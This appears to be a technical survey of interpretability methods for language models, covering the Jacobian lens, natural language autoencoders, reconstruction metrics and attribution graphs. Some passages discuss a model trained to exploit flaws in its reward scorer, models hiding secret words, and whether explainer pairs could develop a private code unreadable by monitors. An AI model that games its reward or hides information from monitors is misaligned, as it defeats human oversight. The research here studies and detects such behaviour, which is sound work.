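A transformer chooses its next token by multiplying the final residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are scores called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)),

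where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. The result is a ranked list of tokens, and no extra training is necessary.

The logit lens works well in late layers, whose vectors are already close to the final one because each layer only adds to the residual stream. It works less well in earlier layers, which may represent a concept with a different direction from the one that produces the word.

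Suppose the final vector needs a component along (0, 1) for the model to write "spider", but an early layer represents spiders as (1, 0). Later layers add (0, 1) whenever (1, 0) is present. The early vector gets a logit lens score of 0 for "spider", even though it leads to a final vector of (1, 1), which gets a score of 1.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what the later layers do to each direction. Their tool is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the change in each entry of the final vector when an entry of the earlier vector changes slightly. They average it over many contexts:

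J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

The average covers a thousand prompts, every token position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on words the model may write later, as well as on the next one. The readout is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

In the spider example, J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), so "spider" gets its score of 1. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

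The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In a question about a spider's legs, a small change along the spider direction may mainly affect the number that comes next. Over a thousand prompts, these prompt-specific effects tend to cancel, leaving the direction's general tendency to make the model write "spider". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) similarly derives that averaging favours directions whose effects are consistent across contexts and token positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that a small share of position pairs contributes most of the Jacobian's size, and proposes leaving out the rest as noise.

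Each row of W_U · J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. These "lens vectors" resemble the concept directions of TCAV but require no labelled examples. However, a concept without a single-token name has no vector of its own in the basic version.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in a range of layers was "orange". In the last few layers it was "edly", the next piece of text to copy. When a larger model, Opus 4.5, answered 49 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and then 42 reached the top of the list in earlier layers.

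An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early instead of intermediate steps like these.

In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens gives noisy lists that mostly can't be interpreted. In Sonnet 4.5, the lists are readable from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through. The early layers may contain nothing that corresponds to words, or the lens may fail to detect what is there. To check for this boundary without the lens, the team fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations shifted smoothly as the proportions of the blend changed. From about the 38 percent mark, they jumped from one country to the other, so something in the network seems to change there.

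The lens also captures only a small part of a layer's activations. The team approximated each activation vector by a sum of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, and this word-linked part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Many of the sparse autoencoder latents outside it concerned syntax and other low-level processing.

### Swapping one word for another

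A part with so little of the variance could still matter for the output. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the network. If v_s and v_t are the lens vectors of the old and new concepts and V is the matrix with these two columns, then

c = V⁺h and h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the strengths c of the two vectors in the activation h, and σ swaps them. If "soccer" has a strength of 3 and "rugby" 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and the part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

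In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The team replaced the item with one that was not among the ten most likely answers. The swap counted as a success if the new item entered the top five outputs, which it did in 88 percent of trials.

They also built a vector for each concept without the lens, using the model's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]." They split each vector into a word-linked part, which held about 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and the remainder. After they rescaled both parts to the same size, swapping the word-linked part succeeded in 59 percent of trials and swapping the remainder succeeded in 5 percent.

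This result is not very surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their average effect on output words, so changing them should affect which word the model outputs. Questions that require an unspoken intermediate step are a stricter test. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

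In tests on 50 such questions, the intermediate concept was replaced with a random one of the same kind. The answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 percent of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8", and that the spider vector did not work only because it already contained some of the direction for "8".

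The team then repeated the split on 90 two-step questions. The table compares the two experiments, which have different standards of success. The last row shows the result of changing the remainder while holding the word-linked activations at their original values.

| Part swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
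| Word-linked part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-linked part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Changing the remainder had a considerable effect on two-step questions, but most of that effect disappeared when the change could not reach the word-linked part in later layers. The lens therefore captures a part of the activations that the model relies on for this kind of reasoning.

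It doesn't work equally well for every concept. In another experiment, the team swapped items such as countries, months, animals and number words in sentences that tested different facts about them. If the team replaced France with China, for example, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. They failed most often when the original concept had been weak in the lens before the swap.

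A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the output. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the same swap.

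When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. An explanation based on lens vectors will therefore be more useful for some predictions than for others.

Outside researchers can't repeat the exact swaps because the Claude models' weights are not public, but the website Neuronpedia offers Jacobian lens readouts for open models.

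### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can include "rabbit" and "rhyme" without indicating that the model plans to end a line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained a pair of language models to put activations into sentences and back again. Both start as copies of the model under study:

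- **The verbalizer** receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation vector h inserted where the embedding of a placeholder word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages, z.
- **The reconstructor** consists of the model's layers up to the one under study. It reads only the description z and calculates an estimate R(z) of the original vector.

Training reduces the average squared error

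L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients can't pass through it. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those with the smallest reconstruction errors.

The reconstruction error can be low even when a description is unreadable or false. In early runs, the verbalizer's text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up, in which they gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the text that led up to each activation and asked what a language model reading it must be "thinking about". They trained the verbalizer to write these answers from the activations and the reconstructor to recover the activations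 from the answers. During the main training, they also penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from its earlier style.

After the warm-up, the descriptions typically recovered 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Opus 4.5 had never seen the activations, so guesses from the text are enough to reconstruct a good part of them. After full training, the descriptions recovered 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance for three Claude models, at a layer two-thirds of the way through.

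*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises this starting point, in which Claude guesses another model's thoughts for about 500,000 snippets of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that starting from these guesses introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit the biases by using mostly ordinary text, which has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might imagine.

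The method also requires a lot of computation. Training a pair for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Editing a description

A sentence can't have a gradient, so the attribution formulas don't apply to it directly. But a researcher can edit the sentence, use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations, and see what happens to the output.

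Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, the description of the activations already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and calculated

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

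They added this direction to the activation at the line break, scaled by a strength α:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in the smaller Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

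Because the edit contained the word "mouse", it might simply have made that word more likely. The team's other experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit named no number. The researchers acknowledge that the behaviour was sensitive to small prompt details and that they could not reproduce the setting on the public version of the model.

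Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker interpretation, in which the added direction carries the content of the edit and the model may therefore respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this interpretation, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice of number, but doesn't show whether the activation is a belief or something else, such as a record of the instructions.

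### False claims

Descriptions often contain false statements about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the input text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly constant during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

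Most false claims were still related to the text. Claims about the text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and puts little weight on any single detail.

The training error penalizes such mistakes only slightly, because the reconstructor can still produce roughly the right vector from a wrong source of the right kind. When the team deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones raised the error most. But removing false claims related to the text raised it more than removing unrelated ones, so some false claims helped the reconstruction.

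Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is true of it. Similarly, "the man in the navy coat" can lead someone to the right person in a room even if his coat is black.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor from one publicly released autoencoder to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The genuine description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then edited genuine descriptions to make a single claim false. The original beat the edited version in only 60.2 percent of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from the 50 percent expected by chance.

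This is a small test in a single-author draft, and it treats the verbalizer's original descriptions as true, although some may have contained errors. Still, the reconstructor could barely detect a false detail even with access to the real activation, which a human reader does not have.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims by changing the reward. Working with the open model Qwen3-8B, the researchers added a short final training stage in which a language model checked the descriptions against the text, and the reward favoured true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially. The main drawback was that the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. When they used the new reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full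 of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that the text can confirm or refute, which excludes claims about the model's own processing, such as its plans.

### Hidden codes and declining prose

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code, with word order or punctuation carrying information that no reader would notice. If so, paraphrasing a description should make the reconstruction much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with training. Compressing a description into two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, caused a larger reduction, but these changes also remove content. Denamganaï likewise found that a paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1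 percent of the distance to the description of another activation.

Given these tests, the autoencoders studied so far are unlikely to be using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that one would develop with enough further training.

The quality of the writing declined steadily during training, since nothing rewarded good prose. Bazzani and Mossing found that the content can also become less useful. Results on all their tests improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a book or a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstruction kept improving, so improving the reconstruction does not always improve the explanation.

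### Is the verbalizer reading the activation or guessing?

The most serious objection to generated descriptions is that the verbalizer, a capable language model, could recover the gist of the input from the activation and then write a plausible account of the original model's computation. For the question about the animal that spins webs, the verbalizer might recover "spins webs" and infer "spider" itself, even if the original model had not yet computed it.

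Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier methods reveal information that a person could get from the activations but not from the input or by asking the model. They used factual questions in six categories, such as the currency of a country. A trained verbalizer that received Llama 3.1 8B's activations answered 64 percent correctly on average. The same model, given only the text and the question, also scored 64 percent. An untrained method called Patchscopes scored 38 percent. With Ministral 8B, the trained verbalizer scored 61 percent, and the model given only the text and the question scored 68 percent.

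Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from that text. This method matched the trained verbalizer on most categories. In a controlled test where the verbalizer had knowledge that the original model lacked, the verbalizer often answered from that knowledge.

Part of this criticism applies less to natural language autoencoders. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes fewer than 500 tokens, while the training texts are longer, so it can't copy out the whole input, though it sometimes quotes sentences from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer could make inferences beyond what the activation encodes. Their accuracy tests don't rule this out, because a language model given the full input would probably do well on them.

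Better evidence comes from cases where the text alone doesn't give the answer. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to use it, while mentions of other languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, the references began before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The descriptions led the team to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

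A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained further to hint at a secret word without writing it. Each version has a different word but receives the same user message, and the verbalizer comes from the original model, which has no secret word. If the descriptions name the right word for each version, those words cannot have come from the user's message or the verbalizer's own training.

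Bazzani and Mossing applied their Qwen3-8B autoencoders to models of this kind. The descriptions revealed secret words, and recovery kept improving for most of the training. The descriptions named the word most often at the start of the model's reply, before the reply could contain any hints. They also mentioned concepts that the researchers had added to the activations without changing the text. These results are hard to explain as guesses from the input.

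Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay writer. The model received either the text or descriptions of its own activations at a few random positions. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen3-8B could not readily report from the text.

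But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better still with the text alone, so the text contained clues that a capable model could use. The test also doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B had already identified the writer's native language or whether the trained verbalizer inferred it from traces in the activations. Mossing also co-wrote the original autoencoder study, so the test is not fully independent.

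An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They studied a version of Haiku 3.5 whose developers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of these flaws. Descriptions of the model's activations sometimes mentioned the study, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. Automated investigators with access to the autoencoder found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than those without it.

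However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it also contained some information about the invented study. A comparison between layers gives some evidence that the activations mattered. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the general idea of exploiting them. If the output had come only from information already in the verbalizer, changing the layer should have made little difference.

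A description can also omit something that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found this in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer specific questions about activations. Some oracles trained on a model with a secret word became unable to report that word, although a linear classifier could still find it, even inside the oracle. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles also invent content and give vague answers. Natural language autoencoders may not miss the same things, but their verbalizers are trained models too, so if a description doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the activations lack it.

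### Descriptions and causes

Even a true description of a layer's contents leaves out how the input produced them and what the model did with them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions help someone predict the effect of changing the input. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names had misled the model, which made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when they were changed to a and b.

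They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It received the transcript either alone or with one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models they studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

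The tools changed some answers, but the times they helped were offset by the times they misled. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour. Three of the four authors had also worked on the original autoencoder study, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

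The comparison is demanding because Opus 4.8 can already infer much from a transcript. The same kinds of tool had also helped in audits of models with deliberately hidden behaviours. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit in a different test. They showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong option, then used descriptions of its activations to judge whether the mark had caused its mistake. Neither longer training nor their improved autoencoder made these judgements noticeably better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

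Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them. A predictor that could change activations could have approximated the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

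## How closely do these explanations match what the network computes?

The precision of an explanation depends on what it leaves out of the activation vector a and on whether the network uses the missing part. Researchers check this with three tests of increasing strictness:

1. Rebuild the activations. The researcher calculates an estimate â of the activation vector from the explanation's variables and measures its distance from a.
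2. Preserve the output. She puts â into the network in place of a, runs the remaining layers, and compares the new output g(â) with the original output g(a).
3. Predict interventions. She uses the explanation to predict what will happen when one of its variables changes, then makes the change in the network and compares.

### Rebuilding the activations

The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

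FVE = 1 − Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²,

where ā is the average activation vector and both sums run over a set of test inputs. Suppose a single activation takes the values 1, 3 and 8 on three inputs, and the reconstruction gives 2, 3 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the average of 4 add up to 26, so the score is 1 − 2/26, or about 0.92. By this measure, natural language autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

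The variance-explained score gives more weight to activations that vary more, whether or not they affect the prediction. Suppose a layer has two activations, with variances of 99 and 1, and the later layers use only the second. A reconstruction that keeps only the first scores 0.99 but loses all the information the later layers use, while one that keeps only the second scores 0.01 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Real networks can behave a little like this. In the Jacobian lens experiments, the word-linked part of the activations held less than 10 percent of the variance, but two-step reasoning depended heavily on it.

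### Preserving the output

A more direct test is to run the network on the rebuilt activations. For language models, a common score is loss recovered. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. The score compares the losses of the original model, the model with the rebuilt layer, and the model with that layer set to zero.

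loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

If the loss is 3.0 with the original layer, 8.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.2 with the layer rebuilt, the score is (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.8/5.0 = 96 percent.

The score is inflated because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much. With a less damaging baseline that gave a loss of 4.0, the same reconstruction would score only 80 percent.

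The average can also hide a large failure on a few tokens. If the loss uses natural logarithms and the extra 0.2 is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by about 18 percent. But the same 0.2 could come from one token in 20, with a loss 4 higher on that token and no change on the rest. A rise of 4 turns a probability of 50 percent into less than 1 percent. If those tokens are the answers to arithmetic problems, the score is still 96 percent even though the model can no longer do arithmetic.

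For explanations that use concepts, Yeh and colleagues (2020) proposed a completeness score based on accuracy instead of loss:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

If the network is right 90 percent of the time, predictions from the concepts alone 74 percent, and guessing 10 percent, the score is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80, so the concepts account for 80 percent of the network's advantage over guessing.

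Both scores compare predictions with the right answer, not with the network's answer, so they are subject to the conflict between accuracy and fidelity that Zhou noticed in rule extraction. With accuracies of 0.90 and 0.74, the concepts and the network could agree on anywhere from 64 to 84 percent of the inputs. Agreement is lowest when the concepts are right on every input the network gets wrong, which improves the completeness score but makes the concepts a poor explanation of the network's mistakes.

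Another problem is that a reconstruction can be sufficient for a task even though the part it leaves out would also be sufficient. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) therefore also test whether the reconstruction is necessary, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They replace each activation vector with the average vector plus the reconstruction error a − â, so that only the unexplained part still varies with the input. If the explanation captures everything the task needs, this should lower the task score as much as replacing the whole vector with its average. For example, if the average alone lowers the score by 3 points and the average plus the error lowers it by 2.4, the unexplained part preserves a fifth of what the layer contributes.

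### Certifying a reconstruction

These scores come from a limited sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, add a statistical guarantee for new text from the same source. They replace one layer's activations with the reconstruction from a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and use the result to calculate an upper limit on the original model's expected loss:

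R(M) ≤ R(P) + ε + Δη.

R(M) is the expected loss of the original model. R(P) is the expected loss of a proxy, which is the same model running on rebuilt activations and using only a pool of latents collected beforehand from separate text. The average difference in loss caused by the reconstruction is ε, the share of new texts that need a latent outside the pool is η, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that can occur. The researchers estimate these quantities from a sample and add an allowance for sampling error. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 samples of text, the limit in bits is

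6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.749 = 7.919.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to every token in the vocabulary. This is a low standard, because the original model's measured loss was 5.29 bits and an ordinary statistical bound that ignores the autoencoder gave a limit of about 5.5 bits.

The inequality also includes the damage from the reconstruction twice, in the proxy's loss and in ε. With enough data, a non-vacuous certificate is therefore possible for a layer if the reconstruction loses less than about half of the model's advantage over uniform guessing. The table gives results for several layers of Llama-3-8B. Its third column applies the loss-recovered formula to the published losses, with uniform guessing in place of a zeroed layer. The last column is for a stricter version of the certificate,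 which allows for every possible pool of the same size.

| Layer | Loss with rebuilt activations (original: 5.29) | Loss recovered, relative to guessing | Same most likely token as the original | Samples needed for a non-vacuous certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 11% | 1% | Impossible |
| 12 | 12.13 | 41% | 15% | Impossible |
| 20 | 8.73 | 70% | 36% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 78% | 47% | 150,000 |
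| 28 | 7.84 | 78% | 50% | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 92% | 67% | 10,000 |

At layer 30, the reconstruction recovers 92 percent of the loss by this measure but changes the model's top-ranked token a third of the time. Layer 20 can have a certificate even though the proxy's top-ranked token differs from the original model's in almost two-thirds of cases. A non-vacuous certificate therefore doesn't mean the latents can explain a particular prediction, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to the model's expected loss.

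One example is a syllogism that ends "Therefore, Mira is not completely". The original model continues with "silent". When layer 12 is rebuilt, the model continues with an exclamation mark, and when layer 24 is rebuilt, it continues with "silent" again. In a second syllogism, the next word should be "insoluble". One of the most active latents at layer 24 is associated with "soluble" and "dissolve", which looks like a good explanation, but the rebuilt model no longer produces "insoluble".

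Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tracked the errors from layer to layer. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, while those introduced at layers 24 to 30 hardly grew. Reconstructions at the later layers were also closer to the original from the start, so their advantage did not come only from having fewer layers left to run.

Depth made much less difference in GPT-2 small, so the pattern may not hold for other models. The researchers also kept only the largest latents at each position, 64 in the main comparison, regardless of how the autoencoder normally selected them. This may have made some reconstructions worse. They averaged each prediction with a uniform distribution to limit how much a confident mistake could add to the loss.

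### Predicting interventions

An explanation can reproduce the network's output on every ordinary input and still give the wrong causes. If two activations, a₁ and a₂, are always equal on ordinary inputs, the output could be a₂, a₁ or 5a₁ − 4a₂, and recording activations and outputs on those inputs would not distinguish these rules. Raising a₁ by 1 while keeping a₂ fixed would distinguish them, because the output would rise by 0, 1 or 5 respectively.

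Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded activations never varied, the recordings alone can't determine the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect. This matters because researchers often choose latents by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour, then describe those latents as causes of the behaviour.

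The team compared two ways of predicting the effects of interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. The first method fits a line relating a latent's strength at the last token to the log probability of the answer, then uses the slope to predict the effect of changing the latent. The second uses the gradient estimate from attribution patching at every token position except the first.

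When the researchers set single latents to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the fitted line. The researchers included only interventions that had some effect, and counted a prediction of zero as wrong.

That rule partly explains how the fitted line could do worse than a coin toss. Many of the latents were active only at earlier tokens, which the line did not account for, so it predicted no effect for those latents. Using averages over all positions instead removed most of this problem, but the predicted effects were still too large overall.

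Small changes to latents chosen by a statistical importance score also typically had only 3 to 5 percent of the effect that the slope implied. In one example, the score ranked 39 latents in Gemma 2 9B for the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 35 to 40 percent, so that latent had been suppressing the answer. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results.

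Gradients can also mispredict the effects of large changes. Guo and colleagues strengthened latents by up to five times their highest observed activation. At that strength, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted size for most latents. Gradients are therefore a good way to choose which latents to test, but claims about large changes still need an experiment.

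Makelov and colleagues tested interventions by specifying the desired effect and then looking for a few latents that produce it. They used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To edit a fact about the sentence, such as which name came first, they removed some latents from the activation and added others. They then compared the result with the effect of copying in the whole activation from a sentence with the desired property. They used a dictionary built from labelled examples as the standard.

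The sparse autoencoders' latents were interpretable for this task, but they gave less control over the model than the labelled dictionary did. The autoencoders also tended to learn only the stronger of two relevant concepts, even when the difference was small. Someone reading the latents could therefore miss a weaker concept that the model depended on.

### Attribution graphs

Interventions become harder to predict when an explanation covers many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which show how latents in different layers of a language model influence one another and the output. In one example, a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. In the graph, latents for the word "Digital" activate latents for saying a word with D in the right position, and these support the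 output "DAG".

The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of MLP blocks instead of reconstructing its own input. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these predictions for the output of every MLP gives a replacement model, which uses latents in place of the original neurons.

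For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 percent of prompts, because errors build up from layer to layer. The test used only prompts where the original model gave the right token with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59 percent for its best transcoder and considers this consistent with the original results.

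A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain a given prediction reliably. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate "local" version for each prompt. For each MLP, they add a fixed error term equal to the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position receives from the others, and the scaling factors used to normalise activations. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

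This exact match is not evidence that the latents are right, because the error terms guarantee it. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, so the error term is 3. If an intervention halves the latents' contribution, the local model gives 3.5 + 3 = 6.5. The original MLP might give a different output, such as 5, because the part the transcoder missed can also change.

In the graph, an error term is a node that influences later nodes but has no inputs and no description. Each arrow's weight is activation times gradient, calculated in the local model. The weights of the arrows into a latent add up to its total input before its threshold, so a reader can see how much of that input came from errors.

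Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to summarise the role of the errors. Their completeness score, which is unrelated to that of Yeh and colleagues, is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. Their replacement score counts only routes to the output that start at the prompt rather than at an error node. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37, so the cross-layer design mainly improved the replacement score.

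Errors can make a graph useless for some prompts. One request for malware was written with misspelled words and random capitals. The model refused it, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

Freezing attention causes a different kind of gap, because the graph then leaves out how the model chooses where to attend. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that marks tokens following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model used attention to select that option.

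### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by switching off one latent in the original model and measuring the effect on another. They then compared the size of the effect with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at ordering the effects from small to large.

Predicting the full effect of a change was harder. One layer later, the predicted and actual changes in the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the actual change. Both measures got worse over further layers, as the predicted direction gradually became less accurate and the predicted size could become badly wrong.

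The individual case studies used a looser standard. The researchers usually changed a whole group of latents at once, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and checked whether the output moved in the expected direction. For example, their graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 showed one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the idea of two paths, since the answer kept its first digit and took the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

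The test therefore supports the general claim that the last digit has its own path, but not a precise account of what that path computes.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identifies another source of error in graphs between TopK autoencoders at neighbouring layers of two small Pythia models. These autoencoders keep only the k latents with the highest scores. The usual graph predicts how an intervention will change the scores, but doesn't account for changes in which latents are active.

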